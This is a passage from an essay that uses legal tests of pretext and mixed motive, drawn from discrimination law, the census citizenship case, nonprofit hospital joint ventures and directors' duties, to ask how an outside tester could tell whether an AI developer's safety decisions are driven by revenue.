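Pretext is mostly proved with ordinary evidence, such as a change in the employer's explanation. If an employer blames lateness in the dismissal letter and a tight budget in court, jurors have grounds to doubt both reasons. Suspicious timing helped Murray, whose employer turned against him soon after a strong review. But timing misleads when the employer was already planning the action. In Clark County School District v. Breeden (2001), the Supreme Court inferred nothing from the timing of a transfer that the employer had been considering before it learned of the worker's lawsuit. Departures from procedure are informative because an organisation usually writes its procedures before it knows which decisions they will obstruct.

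Comparable cases are often the best evidence because they hold the stated reason constant. If McDonnell Douglas had rehired white workers who took part in equally serious protests, the protests could not explain why it rejected Green. Comparisons can also support the decision-maker. In *Domanic v. Christian Brothers Automotive Corporation* (Duncan, 2026), a car repair company with a religious mission granted franchises only to professing Christians. An applicant who was Jewish by faith and ancestry argued that it had rejected him for his ancestry. The appeals court found no evidence that the policy was a façade. The company said it had kept to the rule for forty years, and at least two of its more than 250 franchisees were ethnically Jewish Christians.

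Those two are more persuasive than the forty years because they got franchises despite having the ancestry that the company supposedly objected to. An equivalent test for an AI developer would compare two models with the same measured risk but very different expected revenue. If the developer delayed only the model with low expected revenue, risk doesn't explain the difference.

Courts examine public bodies in much the same way. On the day it decided Doyle's case, the Supreme Court also ruled on Arlington Heights, a Chicago suburb that had refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing. The Court listed evidence that could reveal a discriminatory purpose:

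- whether the decision falls more heavily on one race
- its historical background
- the sequence of events that led up to it
- departures from the usual procedure
- departures from the criteria that the body usually treats as decisive
- minutes, reports and statements from the time

The suburb won. It had zoned the land for single-family houses since 1959 and had followed its normal procedure. The item about criteria is probably the most useful for testing a company, because a developer can complete every step of its safety review for one valuable model and still disregard a result that had stopped earlier models.

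Judges have become less willing to let the three McDonnell Douglas steps decide a case. In *Hittle v. City of Stockton*, Justice Thomas (2025) dissented when the Supreme Court declined to hear a Christian fire chief's case. The city had dismissed the chief after an investigator reported misconduct, and two of the four most serious findings concerned attendance at a religious event during working hours. Lower courts ruled against him before trial because he had not shown that the city's reasons were a pretext. Thomas thought the chief had plenty of evidence of discrimination and that the framework had distracted the judges from it. According to SCOTUSblog's *Hittle v. City of Stockton, California*, the chief also asked in his petition why a worker should have to disprove the employer's reason when a decision can have more than one cause. This is a serious weakness in any search for pretext,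 because the stated reason may be true and the suspect motive may still have made the difference, as it did for Ben.

In December 2025 a federal appeals court in the South accepted much of this criticism. In Ismael v. Roundtree, Judge Tjoflat (2025) held that a trial judge had wrongly merged the pretext test with a broader one, which lets a worker rely on a "convincing mosaic" of indirect evidence. Judges there can no longer end a case before trial solely because the worker failed to disprove the employer's reason. LexBlog's *McDonnell Douglas and the Convincing Mosaic* (2025) lists three other appeals courts that allow the mosaic approach. The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement. It declined to hear challenges to the framework in January 2026 (Employment Law Worldview, *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation*, 2026), in May (Mealey's, *High Court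 Rejects Cases On Union Authority, McDonnell Douglas, DEI Bias, More*, 2026), and again in October (Law360, *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*).

The U.S. Supreme Court did make one change in Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025). A heterosexual woman said her employer had passed her over for a lesbian colleague and then given her own job to a gay man. Lower courts required her to show "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. The Court unanimously rejected that extra requirement. A tester could make a similar mistake by requiring more evidence to suspect a company with a safety mission than to suspect any other.

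### The census question

In March 2018 the US Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, decided that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. This explanation was easy to doubt because an undercount of immigrants could have led Democrats to lose seats in Congress. Government experts expected the question to make many immigrants avoid the census, and WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* put the predicted undercount at about 6.5 million people.

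The internal documents described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) show that Ross began work on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing from that period mentions the Voting Rights Act. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his task to "find the best rationale". He first tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office to request the data, though neither enforces the Act. The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after Ross himself contacted the Attorney General. Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the division's letter requesting the data. When census officials offered to discuss other ways of supplying it, the Justice Department declined.

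The Court accepted that no single step was improper, since new officials often arrive with policies in mind and look for support. But Ross had described a routine request from another department, and the documents showed that his own staff had worked hard to obtain it. The Court concluded, by five votes to four, that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived".

The ruling is narrower than that phrase suggests. The Court also held that asking the question was a reasonable choice on the evidence Ross had, and that judges may not reject an agency's stated reason merely because it also had unstated ones. Ross's decision failed because the only reason he gave seemed to have played no part in it, a test close to the sole-motive standard. The Court did not say what his real reason was. The trial judge had found only that it was unknown and unrelated to the Voting Rights Act. This approach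 could suit a tester who needs to know whether a company's explanation is true but not what the company was hiding.

The case also shows how much access such a finding can require. The government's first set of documents was incomplete. After the lawsuit began, Ross filed a second memo disclosing that his department had asked whether the Justice Department would make the request. The challengers then obtained over 12,000 more pages, which the trial judge thought were enough by themselves to prove pretext. The challengers' lawyers never questioned Ross under oath.

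Thomas, joined by two other justices, replied that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because its stated reason was a pretext. He warned that opponents can allege bad motives behind almost any disputed policy, and that courts would face endless demands for internal documents. Justice Samuel Alito went further and denied that judges had any authority to ask whether Ross's reasons were his "real reasons". The worry about this burden is reasonable for courts that review thousands of decisions, but it has less force for a tester who examines a few conflict cases and agrees on access to documents in advance.

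Ross could have tried again with a better explanation, but the government had told the Court that it needed to settle the form by the end of June, and the ruling came on 27 June. The Justice Department announced five days later that the census would not include the question (Congressional Research Service, 2019). The deadline probably did as much as the judgment to keep the question off the census.

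Checking whether the stated reason for a release is a pretext would require the company to commit to a specific reason and hand over earlier messages and drafts. If the invented company said its remaining tests for biological weapons risk were unnecessary, a February email asking staff to find grounds for skipping them would undermine that claim. So would evidence that it had completed the same tests on a less valuable model.

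### Reasons given afterwards

Ross's lawyers could not save the decision by offering a better reason in court. US courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted, a rule that comes from SEC v. Chenery Corp. (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, had stopped managers from profiting on shares they bought while their company was reorganising. The Commission said that earlier court rulings on managers' duties required this. The Supreme Court found that they did not, and refused to consider whether other grounds might have supported the order.

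The Supreme Court applied the rule in Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California (2020). In 2017 the department ended a programme that protected about 700,000 people who had come to the country illegally as children. Its acting head, Elaine Duke, relied on the Attorney General's opinion that the programme was unlawful. After several courts ruled against the department, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, issued a memo with further reasons, including that the programme was bad policy. The Court declined to consider most of them. An agency may explain its original reason more fully or make a new decision for new reasons, but Nielsen had defended the old decision with new reasons. The Court found Duke's explanation inadequate because she had not considered keeping part of the programme, or how far people had come to depend on it.

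Justice Brett Kavanaugh disagreed. He thought the rule should exclude arguments that lawyers invent during a lawsuit, but not a formal statement by the head of the agency. His view has some appeal, since Nielsen had the authority to end the programme herself. But she was defending a decision that was already in court, so she had a strong incentive to add any reasons that would help. Under the majority's rule, courts don't have to work out which of those reasons she would have acted on without the lawsuit.

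Employers face a weaker version of the rule. In McKennon v. Nashville Banner (1995), a newspaper learned only after dismissing a worker that she had copied confidential documents. The Supreme Court held that the copying could not have been the reason for her dismissal, because the newspaper did not know about it at the time. The discovery did reduce what she could recover.

The main objection to holding decision-makers to their first reasons is that it rewards careful drafting. Under this rule, courts test whether the recorded reason is good enough, not whether anyone believed it. In the Chenery case, the Commission reconsidered, reached the same result with a fuller explanation, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947. The Commission may have been sincere, but an insincere agency with good lawyers could have done the same. After the census case, a careful official would also avoid leaving a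 written record of searching for a rationale.

A tester can check even a well-drafted reason against the company's other decisions. If the company says it released a model early because hospitals needed it, the tester can check whether it also hurries models that hospitals need but that earn nothing. The drafts may also show who supplied the reason and when, but a tester who sees only the final document cannot check that. Courts reviewing agencies are normally in the same position, and see internal deliberations only in exceptional circumstances, as in the census case.

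For a release decision, the rule would require the company to file a signed statement of its reasons with someone it doesn't control before the launch. The tester would judge the launch by that statement and ignore any benefits or safeguards the company first mentioned afterwards. To rely on new reasons, the company would have to decide again whether to keep selling the model, and record those reasons too.

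## Charities that earn money

In the United States, a charity pays no federal income tax if it is organised and run "exclusively" for charitable purposes. Many charities also earn a lot of money. A nonprofit hospital may bill for nearly everything it does and compete with a shareholder-owned hospital across town. The IRS and the courts have therefore spent decades deciding whether organisations that earn money still serve their charitable purpose. Judges determine an organisation's purpose mostly by looking at how it operates and who controls it.

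### Two tests and the 1945 rule

A charity has to pass two tests. Under the organisational test in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), its founding documents must limit it to exempt purposes and must not expressly allow it to do more than an insubstantial amount of anything else. A competent lawyer can meet this requirement quickly. The operational test is harder to pass, because it requires the charity to engage primarily in activities that accomplish its exempt purposes, with no more than an insubstantial part of its activities serving any other purpose.

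Judges consider an activity's purpose as well as the activity itself. Selling prescription drugs promotes health, for example, but that alone doesn't make a pharmacy a charity.

The operational test is strict because of a U.S. Supreme Court case about social security taxes, *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945). The Better Business Bureau of Washington taught merchants to deal honestly and consumers to avoid swindles, and it claimed an exemption for educational organisations. The Court found that one of the Bureau's important aims was to promote a profitable business community. It held that a single non-educational purpose, "if substantial in nature, will destroy the exemption", however many educational purposes the organisation also has. Courts now apply the same rule to charities' exemption from income tax.

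This is the any-motive standard with an allowance for trivial motives, whereas most of tax law uses the more lenient primary-motive standard.

However, courts don't fully separate the two standards. The word "primarily" in the operational test suggests a comparison, and the Tax Court, which hears disputes between taxpayers and the IRS, has described some of the evidence it considers as signs of a "forbidden predominant purpose". There is also no fixed threshold for what counts as insubstantial. Nonprofit Law Blog's *501(c)(3) Operational Test* gives the example of a charity that spends 90% of its resources on its mission but gets 90% of its income from activities that use the other 10%. The post gives more weight to the use of resources than to the source of income, but acknowledges that there is no clear cutoff.

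### Signs of commerce

Courts look for signs that an organisation operates like a business. The Tax Court listed the main ones in B.S.W. Group v. Commissioner (1978): how the organisation conducts its activities, how commercial those activities look, and how large its annual and accumulated profits are.

A federal appeals court applied this approach in Living Faith v. Commissioner (1991). Seventh-day Adventists ran vegetarian restaurants and health food shops in keeping with their church's teaching on diet. The judges didn't doubt their faith, but ruled against the organisation because its restaurants competed with ordinary ones, used the food industry's standard pricing formulas, advertised, and had no plans to seek donations.

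Courts may consider a charity's profits when deciding whether it qualifies for tax exemption, but need not treat them as decisive, according to the headnotes in Tax Notes' *American Institute for Economic Research v. United States*. The institute lost because it had a substantial business purpose. Presbyterian and Reformed, a religious publisher, kept its exemption on appeal in 1984 although its books had become very profitable. The appeals court would not treat this success as proof that the publisher had changed its purpose.

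Commercial signs, such as charging market prices, are easier to observe than a charity's motives, but they are a crude guide to those motives. A charity that runs a restaurant may charge market prices because its managers want the money for a clinic, or because they have stopped thinking about the clinic, and the menu would look the same in either case. An AI developer that sells access to its models would show nearly all of these signs from its first day of trading, but an observer could learn little from them about how it decides whether a model is safe to release.

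### Sharing a hospital with investors

A better test arises when a charity and a company own a hospital together, because one owner is supposed to put patients first and the other has shareholders to pay. US hospitals entered many such ventures in the 1990s, usually because the charity needed capital, and they still enter them today. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Intermountain acquires 2 Idaho hospitals from Surgery Partners*, reported on two hospitals that a nonprofit and an investor-owned company had co-owned since 2023.

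The IRS explained its position with two hypothetical ventures in *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998). In both, a charity puts its hospital and everything else it operates into a new company that it owns jointly with a for-profit hospital chain. Each side's share matches what it put in, and the charity plans to spend its share of the earnings on health grants and care for the poor. The IRS approved one venture and rejected the other.

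In the approved venture, the charity appoints three of the five directors. Any three directors can set the budget, choose executives, change the services offered and decide whether to renew the management contract, so the charity's appointees can do all of this without the chain's agreement. An independent company runs the hospital day to day. The governing documents also oblige the directors to serve the community "without regard to the consequences for maximizing profitability", and the charity can enforce that duty under state law.

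In the rejected venture, each side appoints three directors and the documents contain no such duty. A subsidiary of the chain manages the hospital and can renew its own contract. The chief executive and the finance chief both used to work for the chain. The IRS reasoned that the hospital could turn poor people away, and that the charity would need the vote of at least one of the chain's directors to start a new service. It also noted that the charity's directors would get most of their information from the two executives. A director who wants to put patients first may still vote for the chain's plan if the chain's former staff wrote the briefing.

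The charity in the rejected venture lost because it could not establish that its purpose would come first. The IRS didn't say that the charity had bad motives or that anyone would be turned away. Like the same-decision defence, the rule puts the burden of proof on the party that controls the arrangements.

The two ventures differ in nearly every feature, so the ruling gives little guidance on a venture that mixes good and bad features. It still had an immediate effect. Berger reports in *Rev. Rul. 98-15's impact* that the hospital chain Columbia/HCA and a Virginia health foundation dissolved their venture mainly because the IRS would not approve it. In *IRS Rules on Hospital Partnerships*, a critic told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that such deals had given companies as much control as an outright purchase for about half the price.

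### Redlands

The Tax Court decided a real case the following year. Redlands Community Hospital in California wanted to do more outpatient surgery but lacked the money. In 1990 its nonprofit parent formed a partnership with a subsidiary of Surgical Care Affiliates (SCA), a surgery-centre company, and together they bought 61% of a profitable centre two blocks from the hospital. The parent put in about $1.1 million, almost $800,000 of it borrowed from SCA. It then transferred its stake to a new nonprofit, Redlands Surgical Services, which had no other activity and applied for its own exemption.

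The venture in the U.S. Tax Court case *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1999) resembles the one the IRS rejected. Each partner chose two of the four managing directors. Deadlocks went to arbitrators, who had no duty to consider charitable purposes. An SCA company managed the centre for 6% of its gross revenue, under a contract of at least 15 years that the company could extend by another ten. The same man signed the contract for both sides.

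Redlands argued that the court should judge conduct rather than control. It had a reasonable case that its directors acted independently of SCA, since they had voted down SCA's proposals to move all the hospital's outpatient surgery to the centre, to offer operations that required an overnight stay, and to add a type of eye surgery for which they thought the town had too few patients to keep quality high.

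The court replied that Redlands could use its veto to prevent the centre from expanding, but not to make it lower its prices, offer a service the town needed or replace its manager. The vetoes also did not show whether the centre maximised profit on the operations it did perform, and Judge Thornton thought it did. The centre gave no free care, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, accounted for 0.8% of its invoices in the second half of 1993. Redlands's investment returned an average of 27.4% a year.

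One safeguard was a separate agreement for the nonprofit side to supervise the quality of care at the centre. It lapsed after a year, and the court found no sign that anyone had tried to renew it. Redlands's lawyers said they first learned of the lapse in 1998.

The hospital had also promised not to expand or promote its own outpatient surgery, and the number of these operations fell by about 17% in five years. The centre's previous owners had turned down a higher bid partly because they wanted a connection with the hospital. SCA thus paid less because of a charity's reputation. Elon Musk alleges something similar about OpenAI's investors in his charitable-trust claim in Musk v. Altman.

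The Tax Court denied the exemption, citing five factors, none of which it called crucial: no duty to put charity first, no voting majority, no other effective control, a long management contract, and the commercial advantages SCA had gained. An appeals court adopted the decision in 2001. The hospital's president had pointed out, in California Healthline's *Hospital Joint Ventures*, that some of the profits went towards a free clinic. That is evidence of a charitable aim, but the Tax Court was considering how the centre earned its money, not how the hospital later spent it, and held that the activity could not be split into a charitable part and a commercial part.

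### St. David's

St. David's was a harder case because the charity had negotiated better terms and its hospitals did treat the poor. In 1996 this Austin charity, short of money, put all its hospitals into a partnership with Columbia/HCA, which owned 180 hospitals across the country and wanted to enter central Austin. The IRS later withdrew the charity's tax exemption, and St. David's paid the tax under protest and sued for a refund. *St. David's Health Care System Wins Victory in Joint Venture Case* (Woods, 2002) describes how a trial judge ruled for the charity even though it held only half the board seats.

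The government appealed. In *St. David's Health Care System v. United States of America* (2003), the Fifth Circuit wrote that it had no doubt the partnership provided important medical services. It would have been inclined to let the ruling stand if the question had been whether the partnership did any charitable work. But it held that the question was whether the partnership's activities also substantially served HCA's pursuit of profit, and that the way to answer it was to look at who had control. Courts presume that a venture serves profit if a for-profit partner controls it, and that it mainly serves the charity's purpose if the charity keeps control.

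The table compares the two cases with the IRS's invented ventures.

| | Approved venture | Rejected venture | Redlands | St. David's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's seats on the board | 3 of 5 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 4 | Half |
| Written duty | Charity overrides profit | None | None | Manager must meet a standard of community benefit |
| Day-to-day manager | Independent company | Chain's subsidiary | SCA company | HCA subsidiary |
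| Manager's contract | 5 years, renewed by mutual consent | 5 years, renewed at manager's choice | At least 15 years, plus 10 at manager's choice | Until 2050 |
| Can the charity remove the manager alone? | Yes, for cause | No | No | Yes, if the manager endangers the exemption |
| Result | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt | Exempt, after a jury trial |

St. David's had several powers that Redlands lacked. It could dismiss the chief executive without HCA's consent, and it could end the management contract if the manager did something likely to make St. David's lose its tax exemption. It could also sue to enforce the duty to serve the community and, in some circumstances, ask to dissolve the partnership.

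The Fifth Circuit doubted that St. David's would ever use its powers over the partnership. The partnership agreement required the chief executive to report every year on how much charity care the hospitals gave. Nobody seems to have written such a report until the IRS began its audit, and St. David's did not claim to have disciplined the chief executive for the missing reports. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, so the judges didn't expect the charity to sue over every bad decision. The threat to dissolve the partnership was even weaker, because neither partner could compete in Austin for two years afterwards. Its partner, HCA, would have carried on elsewhere, but St. David's worked only in Austin and would in effect have ceased to exist.

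These doubts are the best part of the opinion because they concern incentives rather than paperwork. A right is worth little if using it hurts its owner more than the other side, and both sides know this when they negotiate. The judges also noted that St. David's entered the deal because it needed to, while HCA did so for convenience, which probably affected what each could demand.

But doubts were not enough to decide the case, and the appeals court sent it back for trial. *Court Decision and IRS Revenue Ruling Provide Additional Support* (Sullivan and Mack, 2004) reports that a jury found in March 2004 that St. David's had not ceded control. The government did not appeal. The charity's chief executive said it could have owed nearly $40 million if it had lost, according to Health Law Blog's *U.S. won't appeal jury verdict in St. David's case* (2004).

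Redlands had used its vetoes and lost, while St. David's won despite failing to enforce the one reporting duty that dealt specifically with charity care. St. David's stronger contract may explain the difference. The jurors may also have been influenced by knowing that its hospitals treated people who couldn't pay, although they were supposed to decide only who had control.

### Powers that nobody uses

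When a power has never been used, it is hard to tell why. Redlands argued that neither partner had ever called in the arbitrators, suggesting that the partnership was working well. The Tax Court answered that the partners might have avoided conflict because their purposes had become so similar, and that it couldn't tell from the record whether this was the reason. A safety committee's record of never halting a release is just as hard to interpret. Its members may have seen only safe models, managers may withdraw dangerous ones before the committee meets, or the members may always agree with the managers.

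A tester can sometimes tell these apart by checking whether the charity performs the minor duties that come with a major power. Missing reports are good evidence because sending a reminder takes almost no effort. A charity that doesn't ask for a report it is owed is unlikely to end a partnership worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

The IRS moved towards a narrower idea of control in Revenue Ruling 2004-51, which Sullivan and Mack describe. A university and a company set up an equally owned venture to train teachers by video, with three directors each. The university alone chooses the curriculum, the instructors and the standard for passing, the company alone chooses the locations and the technical staff, and they decide everything else together. The IRS allowed this, although the venture was only a small part of the university's activities. Because the university controlled the decisions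 on which its educational purpose depended, the IRS did not require it to win every vote.

This approach is also sensible for a safety mission. The OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors of OpenAI's business, which gives it more formal control than St. David's ever had, but a tester would care most about its control over the few decisions where safety costs the business a lot of money.

### Does a charitable form predict conduct?

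In both court cases, the judges presumed that a hospital controlled by a charity would mostly serve the charity's purpose. Economists have tested this by comparing nonprofit hospitals with for-profit ones, and the results are mixed.

The test that comes closest to an experiment began in 1990, when California changed how it paid hospitals for treating the poor. Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, followed 397 hospitals through the change. Once poor patients (those uninsured or on Medicaid) accounted for at least 25% of a hospital's costs, the hospital received an extra $240 to $1,052 for each day it treated a Medicaid patient. An average hospital just below the threshold could gain about $3 million a year by attracting a few more poor patients. Since the state created this incentive for its own reasons, differences in how hospitals responded should reveal something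 about the people who ran them.

Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals responded similarly. Both took Medicaid patients from public hospitals, whose share of those patients fell from more than 42% to 29% in five years. Neither took many uninsured patients, who brought in no such payment, and the public hospitals' share of them rose from 38% to 48%.

Only the hospitals' treatment of uninsured patients reveals much about their motives. Once Medicaid patients had become profitable, both charitable and greedy hospitals would want to treat them. Treating uninsured patients served the mission but lost money, and nonprofits behaved no better toward them than for-profits did.

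Duggan also found that for every $100 a nonprofit hospital received from the programme between 1992 and 1995, its net worth rose by $85. At for-profit hospitals the increase was $100, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Both kinds of hospital put most of the money into financial assets rather than buildings, equipment or better care. Duggan concluded that managers of nonprofit hospitals were no more altruistic than managers of for-profit ones.

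That is somewhat stronger than the numbers support. The study can't rule out that the $15 gap is real, in which case nonprofits spent 15% of a very large windfall on something. A careful charity might also save a windfall in case the state changed its mind. Together, though, the saving and the treatment of the uninsured are a serious problem for the presumption in St. David's. Nonprofit boards had full control of these hospitals, with no investors involved, and it made little visible difference.

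Jill Horwitz reached a more favourable result in *Making Profits and Providing Care* (2005), which examined which services hospitals chose to offer rather than how they reacted to a payment. She compared more than thirty services at city hospitals between 1988 and 2000, sorted by whether they usually made money. For-profit hospitals were the most likely to offer profitable services such as heart surgery, government hospitals were the most likely to offer unprofitable ones such as emergency psychiatric care, and nonprofits usually fell in between. For-profits were also quicker to enter home health care when Medicare paid well for it and to leave when the payments fell.

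Her study has a weakness that Duggan's mostly avoids. Hospitals don't get their type of ownership at random, and a nonprofit may offer psychiatric care because of where its founders built it a century ago. She adjusted for differences between hospitals and their surroundings, but such adjustments are never complete. But the choice of services is a better test of a mission than the use of a single windfall, because keeping an unprofitable ward open costs money every year.

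A third test is whether a nonprofit uses market power to raise prices. A federal judge had to predict this in FTC v. Butterworth (1996), when the Federal Trade Commission tried to stop the two largest hospitals in Grand Rapids, Michigan, both nonprofits, from merging. The judge accepted that the merger would give them great power over the local market, but doubted that they would use it to raise prices. An economist hired by the hospitals testified that nonprofits tend not to. Local business leaders sat on the boards, and they had a reason to keep prices down because their firms paid for employees' health care. The hospitals also promised to freeze prices for a time and limit their profit margins, and the judge let the merger proceed once they agreed to make those promises binding.

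Michael Vita and Seth Sacher examined an earlier merger in *The Competitive Effects of Not-for-Profit Hospital Mergers* (2001). In 1990 a nonprofit hospital in Santa Cruz, California, bought its only rival in the city. Its prices then rose by roughly a fifth compared with those of similar hospitals elsewhere, and Vita and Sacher found no improvement in quality that could explain the increase. Both worked for the Federal Trade Commission, which had lost the Butterworth case, so they had some stake in the answer. The study covers only one merger in one city, but it is enough to show that a nonprofit with market power may use it much as a company would. This counts against the judge's general assumption about nonprofits more than against his decision to require binding promises.

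More recent research suggests that the type of owner can matter a great deal when pressure for profit rises sharply. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Atul Gupta and colleagues (2024) studied US nursing homes bought by private equity firms, which buy businesses with investors' money and a lot of debt and usually aim to sell them within several years. The homes took in healthier patients after the sale, so a simple comparison would have made the new owners' results look better than they were. To correct for this, the economists used how far patients lived from the nearest facilities, which affects where people go but should have little to do with how ill they are. They estimated that going to a home owned by private equity raised the risk of death for short-stay Medicare patients by about 11%. They also found that nurse staffing fell.

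Most US nursing homes were already run for profit, so this result mostly reflects a stronger profit motive replacing a weaker one, rather than a company replacing a charity. That may be why the effect is much clearer here than in the hospital studies. An owner's legal form is a poor measure of how badly and how soon it needs money.

Competition probably explains part of the remaining conflict. In a second paper, *Hospital Market Structure And The Behavior Of Not-For-Profit Hospitals* (2000), Duggan found that nonprofit hospitals behaved more like businesses where they had more for-profit competitors. Their boards also differed from those of nonprofits elsewhere. Researchers who average over many markets will therefore find nonprofits in the middle, as Horwitz did, while those who study hospitals under strong financial pressure may find almost no difference. Hospitals with for-profit competitors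 nearby are the more relevant comparison for an organisation with a mission and well-funded rivals, such as an AI developer.

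## Rules on what directors may consider

Even when a charity controls a business, other legal duties determine what the directors may consider when money is tight. Trustees often have to consider one interest and ignore the rest. Company directors may have to use a power only for the purpose it was given, balance several interests, or stay out of decisions in which they have a stake. Each duty requires a court to establish something different about motive, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general combines several of these duties.

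### A single permitted interest

A trustee manages property for other people, the beneficiaries. Under the traditional sole-interest rule in US trust law, a trustee who gives weight to anyone else's interest breaches his duty even if the beneficiaries lose nothing. ERISA, the federal law on workplace pensions, similarly says that people who manage a retirement plan must act "solely in the interest of the participants and beneficiaries".

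The rule allows decisions that happen to benefit someone other than the beneficiaries. In Donovan v. Bierwirth (1982), executives of the aircraft maker Grumman were also trustees of its pension plan, and they used the plan's money to buy Grumman shares while another company was trying to take Grumman over. A federal appeals court accepted that trustees may make a decision that helps the employer, but only after a careful and impartial study of what is best for the beneficiaries, which the executives had not made.

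In Spence v. American Airlines, a pilot sued over the airline's retirement plans, which were worth about $26 billion. The asset manager BlackRock ran many of the plans' investments and voted the shares they held, sometimes in favour of environmental and social proposals. It also owned more than 5% of American's shares and had financed about $400 million of the airline's debt. In January 2025, after a trial without a jury, Judge Reed O'Connor found that the airline had supervised its investment managers as carefully as others in the industry did, but had breached its duty of loyalty by letting its corporate interests and BlackRock's environmental and social aims influence how it ran the plans. He relied partly on the financial ties and on the fact that some staff dealt with BlackRock for both the plans and the airline.

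An airline with no such ties might well have hired BlackRock too, since so many other employers do. If so, American would have had a good same-decision defence under the but-for standard, but the sole-interest rule allows no such defence. What would have happened without the breach did matter to damages, and in September 2025 the judge awarded no money because the pilot had not proved that the breach caused the plans any loss. But he ordered the airline to add independent members to the committee that oversees the plans, and barred it from allowing anyone to vote the plans' shares for non-financial ends.

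A person who wants compensation has to answer both questions, but someone who only wants to know whether money influenced a safety decision only has to answer the first. The rule has a weakness that matters for a safety mission, because a broader permitted interest makes it easier to present another interest as part of it. For example, a pension manager may consider climate change if he thinks it will affect returns, so a manager who cares about the climate for its own sake can describe it as a financial risk.

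### Powers used for the wrong purpose

Company directors in Britain and Australia must use each of their powers for a proper purpose. The leading case is Howard Smith v. Ampol (1974), about the Australian shipping company R.W. Miller. Two shareholders, who together owned 55% of Miller, opposed a takeover by another company, Howard Smith. Miller's directors preferred its offer, so they issued Howard Smith enough new shares to cut the two shareholders' stake to about 37%. The directors said Miller needed the money for its tankers, which was true.

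The Privy Council, a London court that then heard Australian appeals, cancelled the new shares. Lord Wilberforce said a court must first decide what the power is for, and then find the "substantial purpose" for which the directors used it. The power to issue shares exists mainly to raise capital, and the directors had used it mainly to destroy a majority. Their decision was invalid even though they had not acted for personal gain. Wilberforce also held that a court may check how urgently the company needed money. This is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on what the directors say they were thinking.

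Wilberforce's approach is close to the primary-motive standard. In Eclairs v. JKX (2015), Lord Sumption proposed the but-for standard instead. JKX, a British oil and gas company, feared that two shareholders were trying to seize control of it cheaply. Its rules let the board suspend the votes of shareholders who failed to answer questions about who owned their shares. The board used this power just before an annual meeting at which the two were likely to defeat its resolutions. All five judges of the UK Supreme Court held that the board had misused the power by using it to win votes rather than to get answers, which was its purpose.

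Lord Sumption thought it unrealistic to rank directors' purposes by strength. He also saw no reason to uphold a decision merely because the proper purpose was stronger, if the directors would not have made it without the improper one. Only Lord Hodge agreed with him on this. The other three judges left the question open because the lawyers had hardly argued it.

The choice between the two standards matters in cases like Ben's and Carla's. If JKX's board had mainly wanted answers but would not have suspended the shares without the approaching vote, its decision would pass the primary-motive standard and fail Sumption's. If the board had mainly wanted to win the vote but would have suspended the shares over the missing answers anyway, the results would be reversed. Sumption's standard is better at finding decisions that the wrong purpose changed, but it would allow a board to act mainly to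 rig a vote as long as it also had a sufficient proper reason.

Courts in Delaware, where most large US companies register, examine both why directors acted and whether their action was proportionate. In Coster v. UIP (2023), two people each owned half of a property company and could not agree on a board. One, Marion Coster, asked a court to appoint an outsider to run the company. The board then sold shares to a senior employee, which cut Coster's stake to a third and ended the deadlock. The directors wanted to weaken her, but they also wanted to reward the employee and avoid the appointment, which could have caused the company to lose the contracts that supplied its revenue.

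The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the sale. When a board interferes with shareholders' votes, a court first asks whether the board faced a real threat and acted from proper rather than selfish motives. It then asks whether the board's response was reasonable and left shareholders a genuine vote. The second question doesn't require ranking the directors' motives. A tester could adapt it by asking whether a company's reason for skipping a safety test was serious enough to justify the risk.

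The proper-purpose rule suits powers with a narrow, known purpose. Suppose the invented company lets its chief executive waive a safety test that repeats an earlier one. If she waives the biological weapons tests to launch before a rival does, she has misused the power, whether or not the model is dangerous. If the company instead let her waive tests whenever she thought it appropriate, a tester could hardly use the rule to judge her decision.

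### Balancing interests in a public benefit corporation

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation have to balance several interests, and Ebrahim (2026) points out that the board decides how to weigh them. Delaware law protects a director's choice if it is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

This duty rarely exposes a motive because directors are supposed to consider profit. In Verstein's terms, profit counts towards A, the permitted motives, and B is zero. A shareholder could prove that Anthropic's directors launched a model mainly for the money and still lose. She would do better to show that they never considered the public benefit, were uninformed, or had a personal interest in the result. The last argument is limited because Delaware law does not treat a director's shares in a PBC as a conflict merely because the company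 also has a public benefit to serve.

Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the mission. Members of the public cannot, even if the company harms them. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough. Shareholders who own that many may well want the company to give more weight to profit.

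Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to compensate for this. The trustees choose most of the directors and have no financial stake in the company, which makes them better judges of a costly safety decision than most shareholders. But they do not decide whether to release a model, and the directors they choose have the same duty to balance competing interests as any other director. By Anthropic's account, the trust exists to ensure that the company balances those interests responsibly, not that safety always comes first. The trust can therefore influence who the directors are and how seriously they take safety, but it does not stop them from considering profit.

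Reports are the other possible check. Delaware requires a PBC to report only to its shareholders, every two years, though Ebrahim writes that it must report every year to shareholders and the public. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition of lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who opposed the restructuring, notes that public reporting was an extra condition that the attorneys general put on OpenAI.

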